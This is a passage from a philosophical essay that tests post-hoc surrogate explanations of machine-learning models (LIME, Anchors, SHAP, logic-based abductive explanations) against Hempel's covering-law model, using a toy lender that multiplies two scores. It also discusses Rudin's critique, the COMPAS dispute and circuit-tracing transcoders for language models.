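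The tree has the higher fidelity, at 90 per cent, but it cannot explain the applicant's refusal. Both her scores pass its tests, so it approves her, and nobody can deduce her refusal from a model that implies the opposite. The surrogate with 86 per cent fidelity can explain it, because explaining one applicant's result depends on whether the part of the surrogate that covers her is true.

### Must every surrogate be wrong?

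The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks surrogates should not be called explanations at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that such explanations "must be wrong". She argues that if a surrogate were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. Ribeiro and colleagues had conceded something similar, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

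Stefan Buijsman proposed treating a surrogate tree as a template, so that filling in one applicant's details yields an explanation of that applicant's result. Páez uses Rudin's argument to reply that this gives up the truth condition from the start, because surrogates are always false.

The first step of Rudin's argument is too strong. Two different models can produce the same output for every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to convert any random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, into a single tree with identical outputs. Similarly, a table can reproduce all 100 of the lender's decisions without multiplying anything. It gives the lowest acceptable repayment score for each income score (10 for an income score of 2, 7 for a score of 3, 5 for a score of 4, and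 so on).

Rudin could reply that anyone who has a perfect, readable surrogate should use it and discard the original. That is good advice about which model to use, but it doesn't show that the surrogate's rules are false of the original. Her conclusion is still right about most surrogates in practice, because engineers accept some errors to make them simpler than the original.

The lender's surrogate shows that Páez's conclusion doesn't follow from this. A surrogate of this kind is a set of rules joined by "and", so one false rule makes the whole set false. But a D-N argument about one applicant uses only the rule that applies to her. The sum rule is wrong about (3,6), but the argument about (4,4) doesn't rely on what the rule implies about (3,6). Filling in the template gives a true explanation for her, even though it gives a false one for some other people.

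*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) restates the objection as a dilemma, which it attributes to Rudin and others: a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and a simplified one must contain some falsehood. The paper responds that falsehoods can still give understanding. But an explanation can also be simplified without falsehood by covering fewer cases. "Scores that sum to 8 or less lead to refusal" is simpler than the lender's full rule because it leaves out 72 of the 100 applicants, and it makes no false claim about them.

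Rudin also argues that a surrogate that agrees with the target 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, "one cannot trust the explanations". This is a fair warning to someone who knows only the overall figure and so can't tell whether a given applicant is among the errors. In the lender's case, we also know that all the errors are approvals, so the sum rule is right whenever it gives a refusal. To establish this, someone had to compare the two models on every pair of scores or derive the result from the exact rule. For a target with millions of possible inputs, the comparison may be out of reach. Vidal and Schiffer showed that even for a forest and a single tree, checking whether they always agree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

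In Hempel's terms, the sum rule gives a true explanation of the (4,4) refusal even if nobody has confirmed it. But an applicant who has no evidence that the rule holds for people like her has no good reason to accept the explanation, and Rudin is right about applicants in that situation.

Rudin suggests calling the outputs of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends". "Summary" is exact when an engineer claims only that the sum rule matched the lender on the applicants whose records she examined. Hempel denied that such a summary of a finite list can explain any of its entries. The word fits less well if she claims that the rule will hold for every applicant of some kind.

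### Three ways to read a surrogate

Whether a surrogate explains depends on what its proposer claims, and papers often leave this open. The claim may be only that the surrogate is a second system that behaves like the first. The sum rule is then a small separate program, and the law about it is that it outputs "refuse" whenever its inputs sum to 8 or less. That law implies nothing about the lender's computer, just as a law about water implies nothing about a wire. To connect the two, someone has to add that the lender's model also refuses in those cases, and that addition explains the refusal without mentioning the second program. On this reading the surrogate is an analogical model, and Hempel's dispensability argument applies in full. It is also a rather poor analogical model, because one program adds and the other multiplies, so their laws differ in form.

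Someone may instead offer the surrogate as a general description of the target, claiming that the lender's model approves applicants if and only if their scores sum to at least 9. This claim is relevant because it is about the right system, but (3,6) shows that it is false. Rudin and Páez seem to have this reading in mind.

The remaining possibility is to claim that the surrogate holds within a stated region and to a stated accuracy. The refusal half of the sum rule is a claim of this sort, with no error. The approval half also becomes true if it is restricted to applicants with no score below 4. The lender approves every such applicant whose scores sum to at least 9, because the smallest possible product is then 4 × 5 = 20. This restricted rule explains the approval of the applicant with two scores of 5, and it covers 48 of the 58 pairs that the lender approves.

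A stated error matters more when the target's output is a number. Suppose the lender's computer also printed the product of the scores. A linear surrogate for that number near (4,4) would be:

```
product  ≈  4 × (income score + repayment score) − 16
```

If both scores lie between 3 and 5, the surrogate's estimate is never wrong by more than 1. For (4,4) it gives 16, so the true product lies between 15 and 17 and the lender must refuse. For (4,5) it gives 20, so we can infer only that the product lies between 19 and 21. That range includes the cut-off, so the surrogate cannot explain this applicant's approval, even though its estimate is exactly right.

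Read this way, a surrogate is a theoretical model in Hempel's sense. It can meet the test for simplified theories if its makers can say in advance where it applies and how wrong it may be there. LIME does not provide this information by default. Its weights fade gradually with distance, so nothing marks where its coefficients stop applying. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the target is highly non-linear even close to the input. They also note that one can estimate how well the linear model fits the sampled variants and show users the result. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was defined, what fraction of test cases had an acceptable local fit, and where a global surrogate is unreliable.

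The choice of region also changes what a surrogate appears to show. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that when engineers test an image classifier by replacing parts of a picture with plain grey, pixels that were already grey seem to have no effect. When the engineers use a blurred copy instead, which keeps the colours, the classifier can seem to ignore colour altogether. Both results may be correct for the images compared. The mistake is to report that colour does not matter without mentioning the comparison.

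### Surrogates as scientific models

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to the approximate models that scientists use, quoting the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Their example is Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that the developers of explanation methods generally avoid testing their approximations or working out where they hold.

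They borrow Mary Hesse's terms to describe what a user needs to know. For the sum rule, the positive analogy includes its refusals, which always match the lender's, and the negative analogy includes its approval of (3,6), which does not. Anything not yet compared is neutral, so for someone who has seen only the nine pairs near (4,4), the other 91 are neutral. Hesse devised these terms for comparisons between different systems, whereas Newtonian physics is a theory about the planets and bridges themselves. The comparison with scientific models therefore covers both an analogical model and a theoretical one, and under a covering-law account only the theoretical one can explain.

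Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that local approximations can reliably explain only if their limitations are clearly documented and the people who receive them understand those limitations. Hempel would separate these two requirements. The claim is true only if its limits are stated, because without them it is a false generalisation about the whole model. Whether the applicant understands the limits is a pragmatic matter. It affects what she learns from the explanation, but the refusal follows from the premises whether or not she understands them.

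They also doubt that laws are needed. They argue that people who ask for explanations of an algorithm's decisions want everyday explanations, which cite a few causes and need not mention general laws. One alternative they favour is to give the applicant a nearby case with a different result, for example that the lender would have approved her if her income score had been 5. This involves no approximation, because the lender can run its model on (5,4) to check. The statement is useful to her, but it describes one other pair of scores, and her refusal does not follow from it. Hempel would treat it as an elliptical explanation at best, since the listener has to supply a rule that separates the two cases.

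### Explaining and interpreting

Erasmus and colleagues hold that a full list of a network's weights already explains its output, so they have to say what surrogates are for. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object that listing the weights has nothing to do with what practitioners in the field do. Erasmus and colleagues would describe most of that work as interpretation, by which they mean taking an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and producing one that is easier. On this view, people who complain that networks are unexplainable are complaining that nobody has interpreted the available explanation well enough.

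They classify interpretations in several ways. An interpretation is partial if it gives new premises or a new derivation for the same explanandum, and total if every part changes. This sense of "partial" is unrelated to Hempel's partial explanations. An interpretation is local if the new explanation covers only some of the original cases. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. For positive inputs, one can replace this with the simpler rule that the output equals the input, which is exactly true of those cases.

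Interpretations by approximation replace the network with a simpler function whose outputs are similar. LIME is a local approximation in this scheme, and a tree fitted to a whole network is a global one. A tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes, but Erasmus and colleagues note that the tree tends to become very large for useful networks. Capping its size makes it readable but less accurate. If the match becomes nearly perfect, they call this interpretation by isomorphism, and the only remaining benefit is that some people may find a tree more familiar than a network.

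The refusal half of the lender's surrogate fits this scheme well. It has the same explanandum as the argument from the exact rule but a simpler premise, and like the rule for positive numbers, it is true wherever it applies. The approximative cases fit less well. Erasmus and colleagues define the product of an interpretation as another explanation, and they require a D-N explanation to be a sound argument, so its premises must be true. Páez is right that a surrogate with a false general rule does not meet their own standard.

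They could answer that in a total interpretation the explanandum changes too, so the new argument might explain a similar fact instead of the original one. The surrogate's rule does explain the surrogate's own output, but an applicant who asks why the lender refused her is not asking why a second program did. Erasmus and colleagues see the difficulty and say that the two explanations ought to have a special relationship. They suggest that approximation gives some reason to think the second can provide understanding of what the first explains, which is a weaker claim than that the second explains it. An approximate surrogate can support the stronger claim only where someone can say how far off it is, as with the linear formula that put the (4,4) applicant's product between 15 and 17.

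## Can a fidelity score or a guaranteed rule make a surrogate explanatory?

Engineers usually report a surrogate's fidelity as a percentage, and Hempel allowed that a law that holds only in most cases can explain an event. For example, a doctor can explain a recovery by penicillin's high success rate. Someone could therefore defend the lender's surrogate, which approves every applicant whose scores sum to at least 9, by claiming only that the lender usually approves such applicants. A more radical repair is to give up the surrogate and look for a simple rule about the target model that has no exceptions.

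### Fidelity as a statistical law

The surrogate agrees with the lender on 86 of the 100 possible pairs of scores, but that figure includes the refusals, which always match. An argument about an approval needs the share of applicants with a sum of at least 9 whom the lender approves. This is 58 out of 72, or about 81 per cent, if every pair of scores is equally common. Take an applicant who scores 2 for income and 10 for repayment history. Her product is 20, so the lender approves her. The I-S argument would be:

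```
p(approved, sum is at least 9) = 0.81
This applicant's scores sum to at least 9.
===========================================  [makes 81% probable]
The lender's model approves her.
```

Hempel wanted a probability fairly close to 1 but named no threshold, so suppose 0.81 is high enough. The argument still violates maximal specificity, because her scores place her in narrower classes where the probability is different. One of her scores is 2, and of the 14 applicants with a sum of at least 9 and a score of 2 or less, the lender approves 2, or 14 per cent. An argument of the same form then makes it 86 per cent probable that the lender refused her. As with Jones's infection, someone could produce a statistical "explanation" of either outcome.

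Her exact sum gives a different figure again:

| Sum of the two scores | Applicants | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 11 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 12 or more | 45 | 45 | 100% |

Her scores sum to 12. Two scores of at most 10 that sum to 12 or more always have a product of at least 20, so the lender approves everyone in the bottom row. That rule is true and general, and it gives a D-N explanation of her approval without using the 81 per cent figure.

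Higher fidelity would not solve this problem. Even if the surrogate matched the lender on 99.9 per cent of approvals, the probability of approval among applicants with exactly her scores would still be 0 or 1, as it was for identical images in the mammogram network. The statistical argument could satisfy maximal specificity only for someone who did not know her scores, such as a clerk who knew only that they sum to at least 9. But people who run a surrogate on an applicant usually know the applicant's scores.

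Páez objects that a model's reliability does not explain how it reached a prediction, and the same objection applies to a surrogate's fidelity. Engineers calculate the 81 per cent by comparing the surrogate's outputs with those of the lender's model, so the figure indicates only how far to trust the surrogate as a guide to the lender. Hempel's conditions do not require an account of how the model reached its decision, so this objection alone would not disqualify the argument. It does suggest that the surrogate's output is evidence of the lender's decision, much as a post-mortem is evidence of a heart attack.

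### Rules with a stated probability

In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, proposed a method called Anchors, which looks for a rule about the target model instead of fitting a linear surrogate. An anchor is a list of conditions that the input meets. As long as they hold, changes to the rest of the input seldom alter the output. *MAnchors* (2025), which describes a faster version, gives the definition. If f is the target model, x the input and r a rule that x satisfies:

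```
precision(r) = probability that f(z) = f(x),
               where z is a random variant of x that satisfies r
coverage(r)  = how large a share of inputs satisfies r

Choose the r with the greatest coverage for which
    P( precision(r) ≥ τ )  ≥  1 − δ
```

The threshold τ might be 0.95. The method estimates precision by running the target on a sample of variants, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample is misleading.

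*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presented an early form of the method and compared it with LIME on census records and hospital readmissions. The anchors had higher precision at any given level of coverage. Users can also see which inputs an anchor covers, whereas they have to guess which inputs LIME's weights apply to. This is an advantage under a covering-law account too, because a simplified theory has to state its range in advance.

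However, the stated probability brings back the problem with fidelity. The lender refuses the applicant with scores of 1 and 8 because their product is 8. The rule "an income score of 2 or less leads to refusal" covers 20 pairs of scores, and the lender refuses 19 of them, so its precision is 95 per cent if the variants are equally common. The rule "an income score of 1 leads to refusal" has no exceptions but covers only 10 pairs. With τ at 0.95, the definition favours the broader rule. That rule is false as a universal law, because the lender approves (2,10), and it violates maximal specificity as a statistical law, because we know the applicant's income score is 1.

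Setting τ to 1 would select the rule without exceptions. But a sample can show only that exceptions are rare, unless it includes every possible input.

A rule's precision also depends on which variants the method generates. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested Anchors on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s, with the precision threshold set at 0.95. When it measured the resulting rules on samples from a separate probabilistic model of the images, their precision was much lower than 0.95.

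### Rules without exceptions

Researchers in logic-based explainability treat the target model as a set of logical constraints and prove which features of an input are enough to fix its output. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, surveys the field. Its central notion is the abductive explanation. Let κ be the target model, v the input, c the output for v, and X a set of features. X is sufficient if

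```
for every possible input x:
    if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then κ(x) = c
```

A set of features X is sufficient if holding those features at their actual values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped.

For the applicant with scores of 1 and 8, the income score is sufficient by itself, because the repayment score is at most 10 and 1 × 10 is below 20. Her repayment score is not sufficient, since the lender would approve (3,8). For the applicant with two scores of 4, neither score is sufficient, because the lender approves (4,5) and (5,4). Her abductive explanation therefore contains both scores.

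Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, describe a simple way to find such a set. It starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step, an automated reasoner searches for an input that agrees with the remaining features but gets a different output. If there is none, the feature is removed. For (1,8), the reasoner finds no approval without the repayment score, so that score is removed. Removing the income score as well would allow (10,10), which the lender approves, so the income score is kept.

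The order of removal can matter. For an applicant with two scores of 1, either score can be removed but not both, so she has two abductive explanations, one for each score.

An abductive explanation supplies the true generalisation that the surrogate lacked:

```
L     Whenever an applicant's income score is 1,
      the lender's model outputs "refuse".
C     This applicant's income score is 1.
---------------------------------------------------
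E     The model outputs "refuse" for this applicant.
```

L follows from the lender's exact rule, so it is a derivative law for the same reasons as that rule. It also supports a counterfactual that would matter to her, namely that the lender would have refused her even if she had a perfect repayment score. The surrogate does not help here, because her scores sum to 9 and it approves her.

Hempel and Oppenheim did not require every particular fact in an explanans to be necessary. A D-N argument could also mention her repayment score, or her shoe size, and remain valid. An abductive explanation must be minimal, which excludes these unnecessary premises and makes it stricter than a D-N argument in one respect. Marques-Silva shows that minimality matters even for models that people consider readable. In one example, an input's path through a decision tree tests five features, but two of them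 are enough to determine the output.

Some abductive explanations are not very informative. The lender refuses everyone who has a score of 1, so no single score can guarantee an approval. An abductive explanation of an approval must therefore include both scores, and the rule for an applicant with two scores of 5 covers only (5,5). A rule with ranges can cover more. Raising a score never turns an approval into a refusal, so everyone whose scores are both at least 5 gets a loan. That rule explains the same approval and covers 36 pairs.

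### Checking heuristic explanations

Exact methods can also test explanations from LIME and Anchors. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on five public datasets. Each model had 50 trees per class, each at most three tests deep. The researchers computed a LIME or Anchors explanation for every distinct input, then used a solver to check whether any possible input fitted the explanation but got a different output.

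In the table below, an explanation fails if at least one such input exists. The last two columns give the average number of features in an anchor and in the corrected, minimal version.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME fails | Anchors fails | Features in anchor | Features after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online loans (lending) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
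| Released prisoners (recidivism) | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Criminal defendants (compas) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk (german) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Most of the anchors failed because they were too short. On the German credit data, an average anchor listed about two features, while the corrected version needed nine. On the lending data, one or two features were usually enough, and Anchors was nearly always right.

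For a pit viper in a small zoo dataset, Anchors gave the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. The rule fails for a toad in the same dataset, which meets these conditions but is classified by the model as an amphibian. The corrected rule is that an animal with a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs is a reptile.

The 99.7 per cent failure rate means that almost none of the anchors was a true universal generalisation, which is what a D-N argument needs. It doesn't mean that the anchors usually gave wrong predictions. An anchor with a threshold of 0.95 allows for exceptions, but in this test a single exception anywhere in the input space counts as a failure. The rule about income scores of 2 or less would fail because of (2,10) alone. LIME's failure rate is also easy to misread, because LIME gives weights to features and does not claim that the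 listed features are sufficient.

The solver also checks inputs that could never occur, such as an unmarried husband. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) excludes many of these using rules extracted from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". The study used 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model: lists of if-then rules, boosted trees and small neural networks. With the impossible inputs excluded, the share of correct anchors rose from 7–24 to 70–74 per cent, depending on the type of model. LIME's share rose from 6–38 to 31–61 per cent, and SHAP's from 49–73 to 92–95 per cent. For LIME and SHAP, the explanation included every feature whose weight supported the decision. This favours long lists of features, which are more likely to fix the output, and most of the correct explanations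 contained unnecessary features.

Excluding impossible inputs is reasonable, but it matters why they are impossible. A husband is married by definition. But in one of Yu and colleagues' small examples, the background knowledge includes the rule that every man living outside a family is separated, which is true of the few people in the example but not of men in general. Similarly, suppose no applicant with an income score of 2 has ever had a repayment score of 10. Then every past applicant with an income score of 2 or less was refused. But the lender's model would approve the first applicant to score (2,10), so the generalisation is an accident, like the baldness of the school board. Yu and colleagues partly address this by identifying which background rules each explanation relies on, so that people can examine them. In a covering-law explanation, those rules belong among the premises and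 must be true.

### The cost of exact rules

Exact explanations are quick to compute for models of the kind in these audits. Yu and colleagues found them in 2 milliseconds on average for the rule lists, 80 for the boosted trees and 196 for the small networks. Anchors took between 351 milliseconds and 11 seconds. Lenders often have applicant data in tables, and boosted trees are among the most widely used models, so computing time is not a good general reason to give applicants an unverified rule. However, an exact method needs the model itself, while LIME and Anchors need only its outputs. A refused applicant would have to rely on the lender or an auditor to run the exact method.

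Large neural networks are much harder, because each check must determine whether any of a vast number of inputs would change the output. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) say in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that fully minimal explanations are difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units. The largest network they tested, an image classifier, had about 230,000 such units and 17.2 million parameters. On small colour photographs, a standard explanation for this network took more than seven hours per image, while a new kind they propose took about 1.8 hours.

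The drawback of this speed is that when the solver runs out of time on a pixel, the standard method keeps that pixel in the explanation, whether or not it matters. On handwritten digits, the explanations for the largest network contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and the solver had not shown that any of them was necessary. The new kind of explanation from De Palma and colleagues separates pixels that can change the output from pixels on which the solver reached no answer. Hempel set no limit on the number of premises, so 452 pixels can still explain a classification, but they do not give users the short, readable account that engineers build surrogates to provide.

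These guarantees are also local. In the experiment with digits, each remaining pixel could change by at most a quarter of the full brightness range. The lender's rule shows the effect of such a limit. If all scores are possible, the approval of an applicant who scores 5 for both income and repayment depends on both scores. If her repayment score can vary by only one point, her income score is sufficient, because even 5 × 4 reaches 20. The restricted rule is true and states its range, so it can explain her approval, but it would be false without the restriction.

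Approximate reasoning extends these methods further. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) report the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common design for image networks, on the same set of colour photographs, where exact methods become impractical. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs instead of the outputs themselves. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case the bounds allow, it also scores highest in the network. Large language models, with billions of parameters, are far bigger than any of these image classifiers.

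### Rules computed on a surrogate

Computing an exact rule for a small surrogate takes less computation than computing one for the large target, but the rule may not hold for the target. Boumazouza and colleagues note that some earlier work applied surrogate rules in this way, although the guarantee need not hold for the original model. For example, both the lender's model and its surrogate approve an applicant with an income score of 8 and a repayment score of 5. Her income score is provably sufficient for approval by the surrogate, since 8 plus any repayment score is at least 9. But the lender refuses applicants with scores of (8,1) and (8,2), so anyone who uses the surrogate's rule to explain the lender's decision relies on a false premise.

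Refusals do carry over, because the lender refuses everyone the surrogate refuses. For an applicant with scores of 1 and 6, the surrogate's abductive explanation contains both scores, which are also sufficient for the lender's refusal. But the explanation is not minimal for the lender, because the income score alone is enough.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a relation of this kind deliberately. Its method builds a smaller version of a neural network so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is provably sufficient for the original. An explanation found this way may include features that the original does not need, so the method enlarges the smaller network in steps, and the explanation shrinks until it is minimal for the original too.

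A surrogate with a proven relation to its target can explain decisions that a surrogate with only a margin of error cannot. The linear formula for the lender's product, 4 × (income score + repayment score) − 16, gives exactly 20 for an applicant with scores of 4 and 5. With a possible error of 1 in either direction, that did not settle whether her product reached the cut-off. But the formula's error has a definite direction when both scores are at least 4:

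```
a × b − (4a + 4b − 16)  =  (a − 4) × (b − 4)  ≥  0
```

The true product is therefore never below the surrogate's estimate in this region. Since the estimate for (4,5) is 20, her product is at least 20 and the lender must approve her. The explanatory premise is the inequality, a true general statement about the lender's own calculation.

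## Can a surrogate match a model's outputs and still misreport how it works?

The inequality in the last example concerns the product of two scores, which the lender's computer calculates. It is also true that the lender refuses everyone whose scores sum to 8 or less, and this rule implies that the lender refuses the applicant who scores 4 on both. But the computer never adds her scores. This matters only if Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions are not enough for an explanation. By the 1960s, philosophers had found several arguments that seem to meet all four and explain nothing.

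### The flagpole and the hexed salt

A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole's shadow is 10 metres long, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. But the same law, the sun's position and the length of the shadow also imply that the pole is 10 metres high, and hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains the height. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger and traces the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

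Salmon also discusses a barometer. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading drops sharply. Someone who sees the drop can deduce the storm, but the drop doesn't explain it, since atmospheric conditions cause both. A surrogate's output is rather like the barometer's reading. If an engineer applies the sum rule to an applicant's scores and the result is a refusal, the engineer can predict that the lender will refuse her too, but her scores cause both refusals.

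In another example, a person casts a "dissolving spell" on some table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed table salt dissolves in water, and this is hexed table salt, so it dissolved. Both premises are true, because all table salt dissolves in water, and the conclusion wouldn't follow without the law. But the spell had no effect on whether the salt dissolved.

### Adding and multiplying

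The argument from the sum of the applicant's scores has neither of these faults. The computer reads her scores before it decides, so requiring explanations to cite causes would rule out the shadow but not her scores. The sum also isn't irrelevant in the way the spell is. Dropping "hexed" from the law about salt leaves a wider law that is still true, but dropping the sum from the rule about refusals leaves the false claim that the lender refuses everyone. The lender refuses all 28 pairs of scores that sum to 8 or less, but only 14 of the other 72.

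The rule gives a false impression of how the lender decides. If the lender added scores and required 9, an applicant with scores of 2 and 6 would need one more point. But the lender multiplies the scores, and one more point would give her a product of 18 (3 × 6) or 14 (2 × 7), so the lender would still refuse her. The bad advice to gain one point comes from the further assumption that the lender adds, not from the rule about refusals, which doesn't cover sums of 9.

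A defender of Hempel can use this to reply that a D-N argument explains a sentence, in this case that the model outputs "refuse" for this applicant. Someone who asks how the computer got there wants a different sentence explained, for example that it calculated 16, compared this with 20 and then output "refuse". The sum rule doesn't imply that the computer calculated 16, so it can't explain this second sentence under Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of a valid deduction. On this reply, the surrogate explains what the lender decided but not how. Similarly, the law that copper lengthens when heated explains why a rod got longer without mentioning atoms.

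The defender can also point out that "scores that sum to 8 or less" is only a way of picking out 28 pairs. A list or a shaded triangle on a chart could pick out the same pairs, and the claim that the lender refuses all of them would have the same content. The rule uses addition to describe the pairs and includes no claim that the computer adds.

This reply will not satisfy people who think that explaining an event means saying what produced it. Salmon reports that Hempel considered and rejected that view in 1965. Hempel accepted that some D-N explanations are causal but denied that all are, and he did not require the explaining facts to precede the event. His conditions therefore allow someone to explain an eclipse by the positions of the earth, sun and moon after it. A reader who finds that absurd has to add a condition, and it is hard to find one that gives the right result for the lender.

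Bromberger proposed one in 1966. He kept Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions but held that a why-question asks about a departure from some general rule, and that the answer must come from a true law with an "unless" clause. No pendulum swings with a certain period unless its string has a certain length, so the length explains the period. The reverse law, that no pendulum has a string of that length unless it swings with that period, is false, because the pendulum may be hanging still. Applied to the lender, this gives:

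```
The lender refuses nobody unless the scores multiply
to less than 20.                                        true

The lender refuses nobody unless the scores sum
to 8 or less.                                           false: (3,6)
```

The product therefore explains the refusal and the sum does not. This may seem right, but the sum fails because it misses 14 refusals, not because of how the computer works. An income score of 1 would fail too, since the lender also refuses people with higher income scores, yet that score guarantees a refusal and seems a good reason for one. One could also repair the second law by adding the 14 missing pairs to its "unless" clause, though one of Bromberger's further restrictions on such laws may rule this out. Salmon adds that the philosopher Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the proposal doesn't work even for the cases it was meant to cover.

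A more direct approach is to require that the explanation follow the model's own steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, called "fidelity" so far, requires only the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's closely at each layer. For the applicant who scores 4 on both, the sum rule computes an intermediate value of 8 and the lender's model computes 16, so the rule gets her output right but is not explanatorily faithful.

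Hempel's schema doesn't include this requirement. One can add it or, as the defender suggests, include the steps in the explanandum. Either way, matching outputs are not enough to show that a surrogate correctly reports how the model works.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The lender's exact rule is known, so nobody needs to guess whether it adds its inputs together. Rudin's main example of a mistaken guess is about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. US courts use its scores, but the company keeps the formula secret.

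In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from one county in Florida. Its reporters fitted a model that predicted the scores from facts such as age, criminal record and race. Race still helped predict the scores after the model accounted for the other facts, and ProPublica presented this as evidence of bias against black defendants.

Rudin objects that ProPublica's model was linear, whereas COMPAS seems not to be. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so a linear model may give weight to race to make up for missing the nonlinear effects of those two variables. She considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. In her view, ProPublica should not have concluded that COMPAS relies on the same features as its own model.

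The lender's rule shows how this can happen. Suppose applicants from the north of a city mostly score (4,5), while those from the south mostly score (1,8). The lender approves the first pair and refuses the second, but both sum to 9, so a surrogate that only adds scores can't tell them apart. If engineers add the applicant's address as an input, the surrogate will match the lender much better by counting a southern address against people. But the lender's model doesn't use addresses, so moving north wouldn't help an applicant.

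The surrogate's rule about addresses would be true of most past applicants without being a law, like the statement about the bald school board. The counterfactual shows that it is not a law, and the lender could test this by changing an applicant's address and leaving the scores alone. Nobody outside the company could run the same test on race in COMPAS.

Rudin's argument does not show that COMPAS is fair. ProPublica also reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had received high scores almost twice as often as white defendants. That finding compares the scores with what happened later and doesn't rely on a surrogate. A program can produce such a difference without using race as an input, just as the lender can refuse most southerners without knowing where they live.

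### Different methods, different reasons

If a surrogate revealed how a model works, two good methods applied to the same prediction ought to agree. They often don't, even for a model as simple as the lender's. Take an applicant with an income score of 8 and a repayment score of 2, whom the lender refuses because her product is 16. Three methods give different accounts of her income score:

| Method | Her income score of 8 |
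|---|---|
| Linear fit to neighbouring pairs, as in LIME | has no effect |
| Shares of credit, as in SHAP | raises the chance of approval by 6 points |
| Abductive explanation | is needed to guarantee the refusal |

The linear fit uses the nine pairs within one point of hers. Of these, the lender approves only the three with a repayment score of 3, so the fit gives income a weight of zero. SHAP starts from the 58 per cent of all pairs that the lender approves and reveals her two scores one at a time, in both orders. If income comes first, her score of 8 raises the chance of approval to 80 per cent, and her repayment score then lowers it to 0. If repayment comes first, the chance falls to 10 per cent and then to 0. Income therefore contributes +22 points in the first order and −10 in the second, an average of +6, while repayment contributes −64 on average. An abductive explanation has to include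 both scores, because the lender would approve (10,2) and (8,3).

All three accounts are correct. The first is about small changes, the second is about an average over all applicants, and the third is about what determines the output. They conflict only if someone reads each as measuring how much the lender's model "used" her income.

The linear fit and SHAP also differ in what they can explain. The linear fit supports a true rule with a stated range: the lender refuses everyone who scores 7 to 9 for income and 1 or 2 for repayment. Her refusal follows from that rule. SHAP's figures add up to her result (58 + 6 − 64 = 0), but they always do, because the method divides the known result among the scores, so deducing the refusal from them would be circular.

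The audit by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of how often LIME and SHAP disagree. When impossible inputs were excluded, the features SHAP selected fixed the output at least 92 per cent of the time, and those LIME selected did so at most 61 per cent of the time. If these figures cover the same predictions, the two methods must have selected different features for at least 31 per cent of them. The true rate could be much higher, because two different sets of features may both fix the output or both fail to.

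### Replacing part of a language model

LIME uses only a model's outputs, so it can miss the process behind them. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead build a surrogate for its intermediate steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built such surrogates for a small 18-layer language model and the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. The main components of a typical layer are attention, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the information at each position. The units inside an MLP are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

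Ameisen and colleagues left attention as it was and replaced the MLPs with what they call a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of units called features, which people can often label by looking at the texts that activate them. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If y(l) is the output of the original MLP at layer l, ŷ(l) is the transcoder's version, a(k) is the activity of the features at layer k, and W(k→l) is the set of weights from those features to layer l, then

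```
ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + ... + W(l→l) a(l)

Training minimises    Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖²  +  a penalty for active features
```

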